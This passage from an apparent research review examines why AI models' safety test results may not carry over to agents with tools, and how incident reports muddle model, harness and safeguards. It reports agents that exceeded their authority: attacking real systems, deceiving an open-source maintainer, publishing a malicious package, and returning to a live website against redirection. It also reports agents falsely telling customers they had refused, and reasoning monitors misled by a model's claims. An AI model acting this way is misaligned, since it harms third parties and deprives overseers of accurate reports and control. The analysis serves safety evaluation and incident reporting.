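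A harness's own instructions can also change a model's safety results. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in how insistent the instructions to check for bias were. The mildest chain changed accuracy on bias questions by less than 4 points for every model. Compared with passing the question straight through, the most insistent chain lowered Mistral's accuracy from 88.7 to 66.7 per cent, but Opus's by only 2.3 points. Models became more likely to answer that the passage did not give enough information, even when it did.

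The study has a few limits. Its harnesses are generic, and ReAct called a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. Gringras also built much of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus's results shrinks the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points, but the loss remains clear. Most importantly, the benchmarks score answers, not actions, so they are a much better test of whether safety results hold when the input format changes than of whether they hold when a model is given tools and permissions.

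### From refusing in words to acting with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses to carry it out with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half harmless. The prompts came in sets of three: a plain chat request, a similar request with tools available, and a version with tools in which the prompt also put pressure on the model. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or lacked a required approval.

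Their main measure looks only at harmful requests that the model refused in chat, and gives the share for which it then made an unsafe tool call:

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Of those, unsafe call with tools (%) | Of those, unsafe call under pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 11 |
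| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 10 |

Of 384 harmful chat requests, Qwen refused about 289, and about 150 of those led to unsafe calls once it had tools. Llama refused almost the same share in chat but made fewer than half as many unsafe calls, so their chat refusal rates would not have shown this difference. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

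The harness's standing instructions made a large difference. The share for Gemma was 25 per cent under neutral instructions and 3 per cent with explicit safety reminders, while Qwen's was 63 and 39 per cent. Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in tool mode in four of the five models. Restoring the signal prevented only 13 to 34 per cent of unsafe calls in four models, but 90 per cent in Gemma. These calls were prevented mostly because the models stopped calling tools altogether.

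The tool prompts differed from the chat prompts in wording as well as in the tools available. They explicitly named tools to use, and that change in wording alone might have turned some refusals into compliance. The researchers also scored single requests for tool calls without running them, so a later check in a real product might have stopped some of those calls. All five models are open-weight and well behind today's leading systems.

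*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, March 2026) reports 1,500 runs in a simulated bank that limits the size of each transfer and forbids getting round the limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received the same requests and rules without tools, with tools that allowed violations, and with tools that blocked them. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it broke or tried to break them in 12 to 85 per cent of runs, depending on how the request was framed. Mistral's range was 0 to 76 per cent.

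Part of this contrast is built into the design, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer and its rate of forbidden actions has to be zero. The more meaningful comparison is between what a model writes about a rule and what it does under that rule. Both models complied perfectly in text according to the abstract, but according to the results, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18 per cent of text-only runs for some kinds of request.

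Yu and colleagues also argue that safeguards hide bad intentions, because on one group of requests Llama attempted violations in 82 per cent of runs but completed them in only 41 per cent. That gap can't show what blocking prevented, because the 41 per cent comes from runs in which nothing was blocked. Counting attempts separately is still a good idea, because it distinguishes an agent whose safeguards stop one forbidden request a year from one whose safeguards stop fifty a day.

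A model can also pass refusal tests and still act unsafely as an agent, because the tests don't cover the situations an agent meets. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks in sandboxed project folders. The user's request was reasonable, but a project file might contain malicious text, a shortcut might be risky, or the agent might have to find a warning for itself. On HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had unsafe rates of 0.6 and 0 per cent. On the coding tasks, even the best of the 13 models caused harmful violations in more than 54 per cent of runs. A model that reliably refuses malicious users may still reset a live database because a well-meaning user asked for a reset.

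### Bank rules in five harnesses

The experiments with tools compare chat with action, but a customer choosing between two agents built on the same model needs to know how much safety varies between harnesses. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this in a simulated retail bank with rules based on EU law. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A program scored the actions and messages, and counted a case as correct if the agent neither broke a rule nor refused to do something it should have done.

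| Correct cases (%) | Pipeline | Tool loop | Rules by search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| All four | 90.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 92.1 |

The pipeline looks up the relevant facts in advance and prompts the model for one structured decision. The other four harnesses let the model call tools step by step. Three of them always include the bank's 1,746-word manual in the model's input, and the fourth requires the model to search for the rules it needs.

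Qwen ranked first of the four models when it had a reviewer (a second copy of the same model that could block actions) and last when it had to search for the rules. Its scores in those two setups, 93.6 and 82.1 per cent, differ by 18 cases out of 156. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Huyut found no detectable difference between harnesses. The test of whether harness effects vary by model gave $p = 0.07$, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the changes in ranking are only suggestive.

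The reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent without adding refusals, but used 1.8 times as many input tokens. It did not help agents apply the 14-day limit on withdrawing from a loan, presumably because it made the same mistake in counting days. Agents got only about two thirds of those cases right with or without it. No harness fixed this problem, though a few lines of date code probably would.

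In 26 per cent of the conversations with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not taken the forbidden action. Someone who checked only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Huyut treats the figure as approximate because language models did the labelling and the scripted customer always replied as if the agent had refused.

The bank and its manual are invented, the models are moderately sized, and Huyut switched off their reasoning. Stronger models might count days correctly and respond differently to each harness.

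Evidence from other agents is mixed. Huyut notes that Hu and colleagues found nearly identical rates of harmful violations in three agent frameworks. But in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the same model's safety differed between its maker's own harness and a shared one. They tested ten model and harness configurations on 210 tasks and checked every tool call, file access and message. An agent can open a private record and still give a correct final answer. Violations accumulated as runs grew longer, and most involved access to resources or the passing of information between agents.

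### Where safety resides

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers cannot settle the safety of actions in a model's parameters. They accept that a model can learn to avoid harmful *text*, because the harm is in the words. Whether an *action* is harmful depends on what the user has authorised. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted, a safe action has to satisfy:

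$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

The same request to delete a folder is within the authority of an agent that maintains servers but not of one that reads leases. Safety also depends on whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page the agent read. Li and Zhao conclude that software outside the model should check each action against the permissions granted.

They add that training a model to refuse can make an agent worse. In research they cite, one model trained to resist malicious instructions carried out harmful account deletions in 78 per cent of attacks that lacked the usual warning words, while the original model, without that training, refused. Such defences also made models fail at the first step of 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the original.

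The weak point in their argument is the claim that the model's input does not include the authority granted to the agent. A harness can write the permissions into the input, and models often follow them. When agents could see Huyut's manual, they handled at least 93 per cent of cases correctly in seven of the eleven groups of rules. But writing the permissions down does not guarantee that a model will follow them, as Qwen's 39 per cent under explicit safety reminders shows, so an agent that can do serious damage still needs an outside check.

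An outside check can't replace the model's judgement either. A permission check will let the server keeper delete an old file that the company still needs. A simple product shows how the two work together:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{request}) \times P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{request})$$

Suppose a model requests a harmful action in 2 per cent of tasks and the safeguards let through 5 per cent of those requests. Harm then occurs in one task in 1,000. If the company switches to a model that requests harmful actions in 20 per cent of tasks, the rate rises to one in 100 with the same safeguards. Model tests can give early warning of how often harmful requests will occur, though the harness affects that too, but they can't measure how many of those requests the safeguards will allow.

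The case for model-level testing is partly practical, since most listed agents are built on a few model families and one set of model tests can be relevant to many products. Average differences between harnesses can also be small, as they were for ReAct and for Hu and colleagues' coding agents. But Gringras and Huyut both found individual pairs of model and harness whose scores changed by more than 10 points while the average changed far less.

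A developer could also train its model inside agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support this but doubt it is enough, because other companies will put the model into harnesses its developer has never seen. They cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

The evidence therefore supports Li and Zhao's demand for outside enforcement better than their suggestion that such enforcement is a reason to remove the model's own defences. Permissions belong to the deployment, but the tendency to make dangerous requests comes from the model and harness together, and testing the model is often the way to find the worst cases with the least effort.

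### What an agent can inherit from its model's tests

A model's bad results are generally safer to apply to the agent than its good ones. If a model can't count days, an agent built on it will probably fail at tasks that depend on dates unless the harness does the calculation. A test showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is less reliable evidence about the agent, because tools may provide that ability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study in which a model with tools answered 27.3 per cent of questions about dates correctly, compared with 3.9 per cent for a similar model without them.

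| Result for the model | What to do for the agent |
|---|---|
| It gets a kind of task wrong | Pass on as a warning, unless the harness supplies the missing skill |
| It recalls facts accurately | Pass on as an average |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | Retest with the agent's tools |
| It gives truthful, unbiased answers | Pass on provisionally if the harness keeps the whole question and adds no review step; otherwise retest |
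| It resists flattery and pressure to agree | Retest in the agent's own harness |
| It refuses harmful requests in chat | Retest with the agent's tools and instructions |
| It follows a company's rules | Retest whenever the rules reach the model in a new way |
| It stays within its permissions | Test the deployment, including its safeguards |

The entry on factual recall is based on Gringras, who found no significant loss in any of 18 pairs of model and harness. However, 31 per cent of individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in map-reduce, so only the average carried over.

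A useful retest runs the same cases before and after the change, with the tools and permissions the agent will have in use, and records both attempted and completed actions. Detecting a change of a few points requires hundreds of cases, as it does when comparing capability scores, and detecting rare failures requires more. An agent that causes harm in 1 per cent of tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent test runs without a failure ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$).

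## What goes wrong when safety documents and incident reports mix the layers

A retest of an agent helps other people only if the published results make clear which model, harness and safeguards the testers ran. Safety documents are often vague about this, and news coverage of agents that do harm is usually vaguer. Readers can go wrong in five ways:

| What the evidence covers | What a reader wrongly concludes |
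|---|---|
| Tests of a model | An agent built on the model has passed them |
| A filter in one product | The model itself refuses such requests |
| Harm by an agent in a badly configured environment | Only the model was at fault, or only the configuration |
| An earlier version | The current version behaves the same way |
| A search that found no published safety tests | Nobody tested the agent |

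### Empty fields in the AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index has eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of its 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 fields.

| Kind of agent | Safety fields | Empty | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow (13 agents) | 104 | 69 | 66% |
| Browser (5 agents) | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Chat (12 agents) | 96 | 42 | 44% |
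| All 30 | 240 | 135 | 56% |

The compilers found no information for only about 8 per cent of entries in the other 37 fields, which cover matters such as price, tools and memory. The companies behind 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, and the compilers found no information on outside testing for 23 agents. Published capability benchmark scores exist for nine agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the products of Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one.

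The compilers recorded only what companies publish about the agent itself. If a business platform runs on a GPT model, OpenAI's tests of that model do not fill the platform's fields, so the 135 empty fields don't show how well anyone has tested the underlying models. This rule suits a catalogue of agents because it keeps the compilers from presenting a model's tests as the agent's. But most chat agents rely on their base model's documentation, so a customer who looks for the product's safety report ends up reading about the model. That documentation may describe how the model refuses harmful requests in chat, and there may be no published test of whether it still refuses when it has the product's tools.

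Seven of the 30 agents have system cards that cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, but only four have cards specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study of ChatGPT Agent, the same paper counts just two systems with a "dedicated" card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that Codex and Claude Code have no separate document. OpenAI first reported its safety tests of Codex in an addendum to the card for the o3 and o4-mini models, and Anthropic has reported tests of Claude Code in the cards for its Claude models. The lower figure could also be left over from an earlier draft. Four is the safer number to quote because the paper gives it in its introduction, findings and discussion.

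An empty field can also mislead. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something does not exist. Only one of the five Chinese products has a published safety framework, and they note that the companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. But in their discussion they write that "most agents lack safety evaluations", when their evidence supports only the claim that most agents lack *published* evaluations.

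How much we can infer from an empty field depends on how often companies that test their agents publish something about it. Suppose 60 of every 100 companies test their agents and 30 per cent of those publish something. Then 42 companies test without publishing and 40 do not test. The chance that a company with nothing published has tested its agent is 42/82, or 51 per cent, only slightly below the 60 per cent rate among all companies. If 90 per cent of the testing companies published, the chance would be 6/46, or 13 per cent. Nobody knows the true publication rate, so the Index's figures, though good evidence about disclosure, are rather poor evidence about testing.

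### What a "system card" describes

The title of a safety document used to be a better guide to its contents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents on how a trained model performs in different conditions and for different groups of people. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 also covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. In August 2025 the company returned to the term "model card" for gpt-oss, two models with downloadable weights, because other people would build the systems around them.

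Anthropic published model cards for Claude 2 and Claude 3, then switched to "system card" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Google kept "model card" for its main Gemini releases that year. OpenAI's usage follows the distinction between layers fairly well, but Anthropic's documents kept the same subject after the title changed. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduces its subject as "a large language model" and describes the card as an assessment of the model's capabilities and safety. A catalogue with a field for "system card: yes or no" would credit Anthropic with a document about a system when most of it concerns a model.

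Readers also can't tell from the title which configuration produced each result. For example, developers and outside testers usually run cybersecurity tests with a product's cyber safeguards off, to find out the most that a model can do. The results then describe a model with tools but without the filters that most customers get. Tests of refusals might use the same model with no tools, and one card can report both sets of results under one model name. Readers need the harness, tools and safeguards listed beside each result.

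A safety document can even attribute material to the wrong model. Anthropic has revised the Mythos Preview card since publication, and one correction concerns material that "actually came from Claude Opus 4.6". Anthropic also renamed a measure so that readers would not confuse its internal version of a capability index with the public leaderboard.

### Reports that outlive their subject

OpenAI published ChatGPT Agent's system card in July 2025 and has since changed the models behind the product. The card may still be accurate about the remote browser and the approval steps, but its test results are for a model that customers may no longer be using.

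Incident reports also go out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a simulation of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were still willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time. A buyer who applied the Mythos 5 result to "Claude" as a whole would overstate the danger of the newer models.

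Another of the four incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a copy saved before training finished. If a database recorded only "Opus 4.6", it would attribute the incident to the released model, which had more training and may behave differently.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

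AISI acknowledges its own part in this. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs it had also misconfigured the task prompt, so the task seemed to have no solution within its intended scope. Nothing monitored the exercise as it ran, but AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert when it detected unusual data leaving a test machine.

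One of these choices was to allow open internet access. AISI had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

The exercise covered seven models, so the counts give some evidence about how much the choice of model mattered:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
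| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the model made a large difference, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and material it had left. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore belong to a single chain of events. The five other models averaged fewer than nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would still get through nine runs without an incident about 39 per cent of the time ($0.9^9 \approx 0.39$).

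Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) then tested the model's role more directly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the most serious run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They used the summary that the harness makes when a transcript grows long, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its tool calls, so that nothing reached the real internet.

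Once about four additions had been made, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and may have held back partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

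These replays make it hard to blame the July incident on missing information alone, but they don't show what would have happened with a different harness. Järviniemi and colleagues note that an operator would usually put limits on scope in the system prompt or the user's message, and a model might follow them more reliably there than in a summary of its own earlier work.

The developer and the tester agree on the configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also describes internet access as deliberate and the safeguards as off, and adds that AISI no longer allows such access as standard. The press coverage varied more. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the configuration in its text, but its headline mentions only the models. Scientific American's *AI agents went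 rogue again* refers to "an agent powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5", which distinguishes the agent from the model in a few extra words. Carrier Management (2026) notes that the agents had not escaped from an isolated environment, since AISI had permitted the internet access. Calling the incident an escape would wrongly blame the model for access that the testers had allowed.

### Anthropic's change of mind

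The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment came from other cybersecurity evaluations, built by an outside partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts them with the AISI case. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas Anthropic's models gained it through a misconfiguration, after being told in their prompts that they had none.

When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards finding that the internet was simulated, and that they had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based on the models'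 own statements.

The new conclusion rests on experiments in which Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence in front of them:

- **Mythos 5**, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, mostly carried on when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
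- **Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- **An internal research model** had stopped by itself once it realised that the systems were real. In most reruns it continued, so stopping may have been luck.

The three models responded differently to similar mistakes in the environment, so the environment can't be the whole explanation. But Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If both statements are right, the model and the environment were each necessary for the harm, and dividing the blame between them into percentages would make as little sense as it did for the prompts and the model in the AlienChat case.

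*Addressing Recent Incidents*, from the evaluation company Irregular, explains that its engineers chose a fictional name for a test target that turned out to match a real domain. The instructions included the internal addresses where the model should look. In a handful of runs, with internet access on, models tried to get into the real domain instead. Irregular stresses that the models were not instructed to do this. Anthropic, writing about its own four incidents, notes that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both observations can be true of the same test, and a reader who saw only one company's account might assign the fault to the wrong layer.

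### Safeguards that come with one product

Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. Its findings are useful because each one concerns a change to a single layer:

| Change | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Turn on the cyber classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 | They would have blocked all three |
| Turn on the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode | They would have blocked two of the three |
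| Add the new monitors that block actions live | They catch these behaviours reliably |
| Add monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The monitors that read the reasoning missed Mythos 5 because its repeated statements that the environment was simulated had misled them too. A safeguard outside the model can therefore depend on how the model behaves. A permission rule that blocks uploads would not have this weakness, since it applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

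Auto mode is part of Claude Code, and an agent that another company builds with the Claude Agent SDK starts without it. Readers could easily conclude from these results that "Claude" has such protections. Anthropic's wording makes this mistake more likely by including the auto-mode classifiers among "the safeguards we ship with our production models".

Not every Claude model has the cyber classifiers either. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and ships it without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. AISI is right that its test did not reflect how the general public can use such models. But an invited security team may normally work without those classifiers, which makes the team's own permissions and monitoring much more important.

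AISI (2026) drew a similar lesson in October, when it wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

### Incidents on other people's websites

AISI and Anthropic were investigating their own tests and had the full transcripts. The people an agent affects usually start with much less information. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, covers three events in October 2026. Agents involved in a test by an outside evaluation company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data. Epoch's summary names the evaluator but no model. Naming the evaluator makes sense for a website owner, because the company running the agents is the one that can stop them, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a different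 model would have done the same.

Trajectory Labs published its own account on the same day. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) compares the two accounts. The evaluator had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and they searched Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist. When the evaluator redirected them to a local copy of the site, they twice returned to the live one. Trajectory Labs also disclosed a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

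The evaluator was responsible for the instructions, the network access and the missing supervision. The model may also have contributed, since a different model might have reported that the task was impossible, but estimating its share would require running a second model under the same instructions. AISI had likewise suspected that near-impossible tasks push agents towards rule-breaking solutions, though some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

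Neely argues that no law required either report, and that the two organisations were candid because each knew the other would publish. He infers that voluntary reports can set standards before regulation does. This only works when the affected party knows who ran the agent. In *Incident Investigations*, a list kept by the nonprofit research group Transluce, two of the five entries from September and October 2026 are marked "Model and operator unknown". One is about agents that searched old newspapers through a public web service, and the other is about agents that used public services to answer an exam question. A third entry names several models that tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs, but does not establish that any succeeded.

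The accounts differ most in what they give about the layers around the model:

| Account | Model | Harness | Permissions and safeguards | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, August | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with run counts | An agent working alone over many steps | Internet on, cyber classifiers off, no limits on scope | AISI |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Mythos 5 and other recent models | The summarising step, in detail | Classifiers off, tool results simulated | AISI |
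| Anthropic, September | Four models, one of them internal | One agent at a time, working for 10 to 34 hours | Internet on by mistake, cyber safeguards off | Anthropic, in a partner's environment |
| Epoch AI and Neely | "Frontier" agents | Little detail | Access to the live site | Trajectory Labs |
| Transluce, newspaper searches | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The harness gets the least attention, so if it drops a warning when it shortens a transcript, the model could appear to have ignored that warning.

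### Reporting duties tied to frontier models

A law that requires incident reports has to specify who files them. New York's RAISE Act places duties on developers of frontier models, which it defines by the money and computing power used to train them. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), the act requires these developers to have safety protocols, testing procedures, regular audits and reporting processes. It also creates an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law.

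Suppose the accountant's employer switches its server keeper from Claude to a small model with downloadable weights, and the agent deletes a client's records. If the duty to report depends only on the resources used to train a model, the small model's developer has no such duty, because the model falls below the threshold. The developer would probably never hear of the loss anyway, because the model runs on the employer's own machine. The employer knows what happened, but it doesn't have to report either, because it has not developed a frontier model.

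An agent can be dangerous even when its model is small and falls below the threshold. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 research demonstration in which a University of Toronto team used publicly available models, running locally, to power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads from device to device.

Matias and Zhang would base duties on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which an organisation deploys it. An operator already knows most of this. The employer can look up which folders the server keeper may delete from and whether anybody approves the deletions, even if it doesn't know how much computing power was used to train the model. Matias and Zhang would also spread reporting across the whole supply chain. They want standards for incident reports, rules on conflicts of interest and cheaper ways to file, since they think the present law gives some parties a reason to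 avoid reporting.

However, their statement that compute thresholds "cannot account for AI agents" is too broad. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a law on frontier models at least covers the developers of those models. The clear gaps are agents that run on smaller models and incidents that the model's developer cannot see.

There is also a good case for keeping duties on model developers. Regulators can identify a few large developers before anything goes wrong, whereas the businesses that configure agents are numerous and change constantly. A fault in one model can affect many products, and its developer may be the only party able to correct it. Developers can also hold evidence that nobody else has. Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator, then searched about 481 million more records for other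 incidents. Its analysis of Mythos 5 drew on the model's internal activity and training data, which a customer could not have examined.

Model-based duties can also cover systems that have no product name yet. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved a research model the company used internally. A rule limited to agents on sale would have missed it, and so would the AI Agent Index, which excludes internal products. AISI also expects more risk from capable agents in internal research settings.

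| Incident | Duty on frontier-model developers | Duty on operators of high-risk agents |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's unreleased model attacks an outside system | Applies | Applies if the rule covers internal use |
| A customer's agent on a frontier model leaks data | Applies only if the developer learns of it | Applies |
| An agent on a small open-weight model deletes records | Does not apply | Applies |
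| An evaluator's agents probe a stranger's website | Depends on what the developer knows | Applies if evaluators count as operators |

Incident-reporting duties for models and for systems cover each other's gaps, which is a reason to have both. The EU already divides its rules on serious incidents this way. With both duties, one incident can produce two reports, one from a developer that knows the model and one from an operator that knows the permissions. An agency could combine them only if both reports used the same fields.

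### A minimal record for one incident

The July run in which the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project could have a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | AISI reference INC-2026-07-28-01, discovered on 28 July 2026 |
| Model and version | Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic; AISI's summary gives no build number |
| Harness | Ran the model over many steps and summarised long transcripts; AISI's summary gives no name or version |
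| Instructions | Find protected data on a simulated network; no ban on using the internet or deceiving people |
| Tools and permissions | A virtual machine with open internet access |
| Safeguards on | Isolation from AISI's other systems; general security monitoring |
| Safeguards off or missing | Developer's cyber classifiers off; no monitoring built to watch the run live |
| Operator | AISI |
| Environment | A simulated network, with the real internet also within reach |
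| Outcome | The maintainer refused the code; AISI found no resulting harm |
| Evidence about the model | In replays it kept attacking despite added evidence that the target was real |
| Still missing | Whether this run had the misconfigured task prompt |

The instructions should have their own row because they belong neither to the model nor to its permissions, and they mattered in both the AISI and the Trajectory Labs cases. Safeguards that were on and safeguards that were off should also have separate rows. A single entry of "Sandboxed: yes" would be true of this run, since the virtual machine protected AISI's other systems, but it would suggest that people on the internet were protected too.

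Each blank needs one of the Index's labels. If the harness version is marked "None found", an investigator would know to ask AISI for it, while "None" under live monitoring records a confirmed absence. Each entry also needs a date. On 4 August, the row on the model could have contained little more than AISI's uncertainty about when the agent understood that its actions were real. The replay results came in October, and the date would show a reader of the August version that it is out of date.
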